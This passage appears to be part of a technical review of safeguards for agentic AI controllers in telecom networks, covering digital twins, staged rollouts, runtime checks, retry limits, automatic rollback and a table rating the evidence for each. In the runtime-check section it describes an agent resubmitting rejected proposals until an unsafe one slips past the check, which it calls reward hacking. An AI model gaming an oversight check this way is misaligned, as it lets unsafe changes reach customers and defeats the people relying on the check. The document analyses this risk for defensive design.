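A twin can mislead the controller that relies on it if the real network has changed. Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026), in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, simulated this in a group of seven cells. An energy-saving program and a throughput program disagreed about one cell's power, and a twin predicted which compromise would score best. The researchers then gave the twin the wrong power for the six neighbouring cells. After each action, their method compares the predicted score with the real one and updates a running error:

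new error = 0.7 × old error + 0.3 × latest error

The method follows the twin while this error is below 1 and returns to the setting that has worked best so far when the error is above 1. If every prediction is off by 2 points, the method stops following the twin after two steps. If every prediction is off by 1.1 points, it stops after seven steps, and if the error is always below 1, it never switches.

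When the digital twin's figure for the neighbouring cells' power was wrong by 10 decibels, a controller that always relied on the twin achieved about 53 Mbps across the seven cells, while one that monitored the error achieved about 64 Mbps. Monitoring helped much less when the operator gave energy a higher weight, because the twin's error happened to move the power towards a good setting anyway.

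These results come from favourable conditions. The twin and the "live" network were the same simulator with one different number, and the twin was perfect for the first ten steps of each run. The researchers also chose the threshold of 1 using the runs they reported. The fallback assumes that the best earlier setting is still good, which may not be true after a major failure.

The method also checks the twin only on actions that the network takes. A twin could predict thousands of ordinary power changes correctly and still be wrong about what happens when the core loses a filter, and its average accuracy would hardly show the error. If 98 of 100 dangerous changes would cause local faults and two would cause national outages, a twin that catches all the local faults but misses both outages has a success rate of 98%.

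Rare conditions are difficult to model because operators have little data on them and can seldom experiment on live networks. A digital twin also has to reproduce a flaw to expose it. A twin would have revealed T-Mobile's registration error only if it had run the same software and someone had simulated a region losing its connection.

It therefore makes sense to trust a twin's rejection of a change more readily than its approval, because a mistaken rejection usually wastes some time or energy, while a mistaken approval lets a bad change reach customers. Belter and Głąbowski also point out that predicting an action's likely effects with a twin doesn't settle whether the network should allow the action under current conditions.

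### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, an operator applies a change to a few sites, called the canary, and watches the results before extending it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* lists canary rollouts among the main operational safeguards, along with rollback plans and independent verification.

Unlike a twin, a canary tests the change on the real network. It can reveal a problem only if the problem occurs at one of the first sites. If a fault affects a share *p* of sites at random, the chance that at least one of *n* trial sites has it is

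1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a fault affects one site in 100, a trial at 50 sites has a 39% chance of including an affected site, and a trial at 300 sites has a 95% chance. Engineers must also notice the fault, and a trial that measures only average speed could miss a valley where ten people have lost service.

Some faults also take time to appear. Telstra's Melbourne server ran for months with a flawed GPS card before a restart exposed the error, so a trial of a few days would have missed it. Other faults appear only at scale. An operator who watches a hundred phones reconnect at a trial site learns little about what happens when millions reconnect at once.

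Staging a rollout is hardest in the core network, where one system may serve the whole country. Each phase of Rogers' seven-phase upgrade made different changes, so it was not a staged rollout in this sense.

An operator can introduce an agent region by region, as Chen and colleagues suggested for learned controllers. But the agent may choose a new action every day, so its good behaviour in one region doesn't show that its next action will be safe. For high-risk changes, the operator would need to introduce each new action gradually, as well as the agent itself.

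### Checks just before a change

A runtime check examines each action as the agent proposes it. In the TM Forum trial, software compared every proposal with the promises already made to customers, and could approve it, reject it, postpone it or ask for a different version. If one goal was to save energy and another was to protect a company's network slice, the software could limit the energy saving to fewer cells or move it to a quieter hour.

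The trial is a good guide to what the industry is building, but it provides little evidence of safety. TM Forum's account comes from the project team and gives no count of the harmful actions the check stopped or missed. The team projects savings of more than 30% on operating costs, but this depends on operators switching on other automation once they trust the check.

A check can also be correct when it runs but out of date when the action takes effect, as happened with the slow Enactor at AWS. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) addresses this by checking twice. Suppose an agent proposes to put a quiet cell to sleep. While the software confirms that the neighbouring cells have spare capacity, another agent changes their settings. Just before releasing the command, the software compares the current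 version of those settings with the version it checked, and blocks the command if they differ.

Refusing a command protects the network but leaves the original problem unsolved. In a radio emulation by Liu and colleagues, 77.3% of deliveries arrived on time when the controller did not resend after a refusal. Resending immediately raised this to 89.9% but required modestly more commands. The controller was a script rather than a language model, and the figures measure timeliness, not harm avoided.

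Retries also carry a risk. In TM Forum's trial, a rejected agent receives the reason and can submit a revised proposal without human involvement. This should usually lead to a better proposal, but an agent that keeps trying may eventually find an unsafe one that passes the check, which would be a form of reward hacking. If the check wrongly passes 1% of unsafe proposals, an agent that submits 20 independent ones has an 18% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99²⁰). Liu and colleagues reduce this risk by limiting retries and requiring recorded progress before each new evaluation, which also helps to prevent a retry storm.

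A check enforces only the rules that someone wrote. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* notes that even a sound check can't guarantee safety if its evidence is stale, if the relevant condition is missing from its model, or if the equipment fails to carry out the command. The check can also have a bug, as Facebook's audit tool did.

### What is missing from runtime assurance

Runtime assurance means keeping a system safe while it operates, usually with a simpler, more trusted mechanism that can overrule the main controller. Belter and Głąbowski reviewed this work in September 2026 and concluded that it lacks a general way to supervise many different network controllers at once. Existing methods can check one action or one model, but they don't track when a change by one controller invalidates an earlier approval for another.

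One proposed safeguard is to store each action with the assumptions behind it. An agent might plan to switch off a radio carrier on the assumption that traffic will stay low and no other controller needs the carrier. If another controller then forecasts a busy hour, approval for the action lapses. The software could reduce the carrier's power instead of switching it off, or postpone or reject the action. If the carrier is already off, the software could turn it back on.

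The assumptions behind a decision are hard to identify when the decision comes from a neural network or language model. Belter and Głąbowski suggest identifying them by combining the operator's written rules, a record of network conditions at the time, partial explanations from the model and the results of similar past actions. They accept that the resulting list of assumptions may be incomplete, and they have not yet tested the design.

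Time is another constraint:

time to decide + time to check + time to apply ≤ length of the control cycle

If an xApp runs every 100 milliseconds and needs 70 to decide and 20 to send its command, 10 milliseconds remain for the check. If the check doesn't finish in time, the proposed default is to reject the lower-priority action and let the other proceed. Urgent actions could therefore get the least checking, even though an urgent repair can be a mistake, as T-Mobile's was.

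### Automatic rollback

Rollback returns a system to its last working configuration. Janz and colleagues treat it as a backup for faults the earlier safeguards miss, and propose alerting an operator at the same time. They consider rollback expensive as the main defence, because the fault affects customers before the software reverses it.

*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), which concerns cloud software, sorts repair actions into four types. Software can safely repeat a restartable action and automatically reverse a reversible one. A compensatable action needs a separate repair step, and an irreversible one cannot be undone. The design excludes irreversible actions by default, but the paper notes that a reversible action can also do harm before it is reversed. For example, one command can restore an antenna's angle, but an emergency call may already have failed.

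People don't always agree on which actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi rated software tools on a five-level scale, and a reviewer's ratings matched their draft labels for only 75 of 148 tools. The reviewer was one of the two authors and had help from an AI system, so the result doesn't measure independent agreement. But it does suggest that an operator should test whether an action can be reversed instead of relying on a label.

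Rollback can also erase later work. Suppose software saves a base station's configuration at noon, an agent misconfigures the antenna at 12:05, and an engineer adds a safety limit at 12:10. Restoring the noon configuration would remove both the agent's mistake and the engineer's limit. Waghmare and Sufi saw rollback erase later edits in tests with text files. Merging the old and new versions preserved later edits to separate paragraphs, but a person still had to resolve overlapping edits.

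*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that an agent restored to an earlier state may repeat requests it has already sent. If one of those requests was irreversible, its effect happens twice. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey provide any way to roll back. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating rollback as a tested procedure that also covers software versions, stored data and effects on outside systems.

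Some systems use reversibility to decide whether an action needs a person's approval. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) calculates a confidence score for repairs to cloud services:

confidence = 1 − (people or systems affected / largest number affected by any option) × (1 − *r*)

The variable *r* measures how easily an action can be reversed, from 0 to 1. Actions that score at least 0.6 run automatically. The values of *r* come from 30 hand-labelled recoveries and are 0.9 for a configuration rollback, 0.3 for moving traffic and 0.1 for a restart.

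A weakness of the formula is that it compares each option only with the others available. If moving traffic affects 5 million customers and another option affects 10 million, the move scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65 and runs automatically. If the move affects only 5,000 customers but every other option affects fewer, it scores 0.3 and a person has to review it. A configuration rollback never scores below 0.9, so it always runs automatically, however many customers it affects.

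That could be dangerous in a telecom network, where a rollback can be followed by a surge of registrations like AT&T's in 2024.

Rollback also has to work when the network is down. Some routers can restore their previous configuration unless an engineer confirms the new one within a set time. The timer runs on the router, so it doesn't need a working connection. At Rogers, a ten-minute timer could have restored the filter long before engineers reached the equipment. But core routers began to fail within two minutes and might still have needed a restart.

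### How well each safeguard is supported

In the table, "live" means evidence from a working network, "simulation" includes emulators and laboratory tests, and "argument" means reasoning without direct measurement. A dash means the safeguard offers little help against that problem.

| Safeguard | Wrong target | Oscillation | Conflict | Cascade | Loss of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions and caps | Simulation: protect only the needs someone listed | Live: ARPANET's limit on each update | Argument: separate permissions avoid overlaps | Live: Rogers' limit on reconnecting phones | Argument: bar agents from the management network |
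| Rules for settling conflicts | — | Argument: stop two controllers from undoing each other's changes | Simulation: fewer weak signals than with no rule | — | — |
| Digital twin | Argument: only if it measures what the target omits | Argument: only if it models delays | Simulation: helps if software monitors the twin's errors | Argument: only if it contains the hidden flaw | Argument: can rehearse the loss of a connection |
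| Staged rollout | Argument: limits harm to the first sites | Argument: may miss swings that need the whole network | Argument: only if the other controllers are active there | Argument: weak for the core | Argument: limits the loss to the first sites |
| Runtime checks | Argument: enforce only written rules | Argument: can block rapid reversals | Simulation: a second check catches outdated approvals | Argument: can stop a harmful change but not a cascade already under way | Argument: can require a working backup connection first |
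| Automatic rollback | Argument: only if a measurement reveals the harm | Argument: can add to the swings | Simulation: agents revised plans that failed | Live: removed AT&T's fault but caused a surge | Argument: needs a timer on the equipment |
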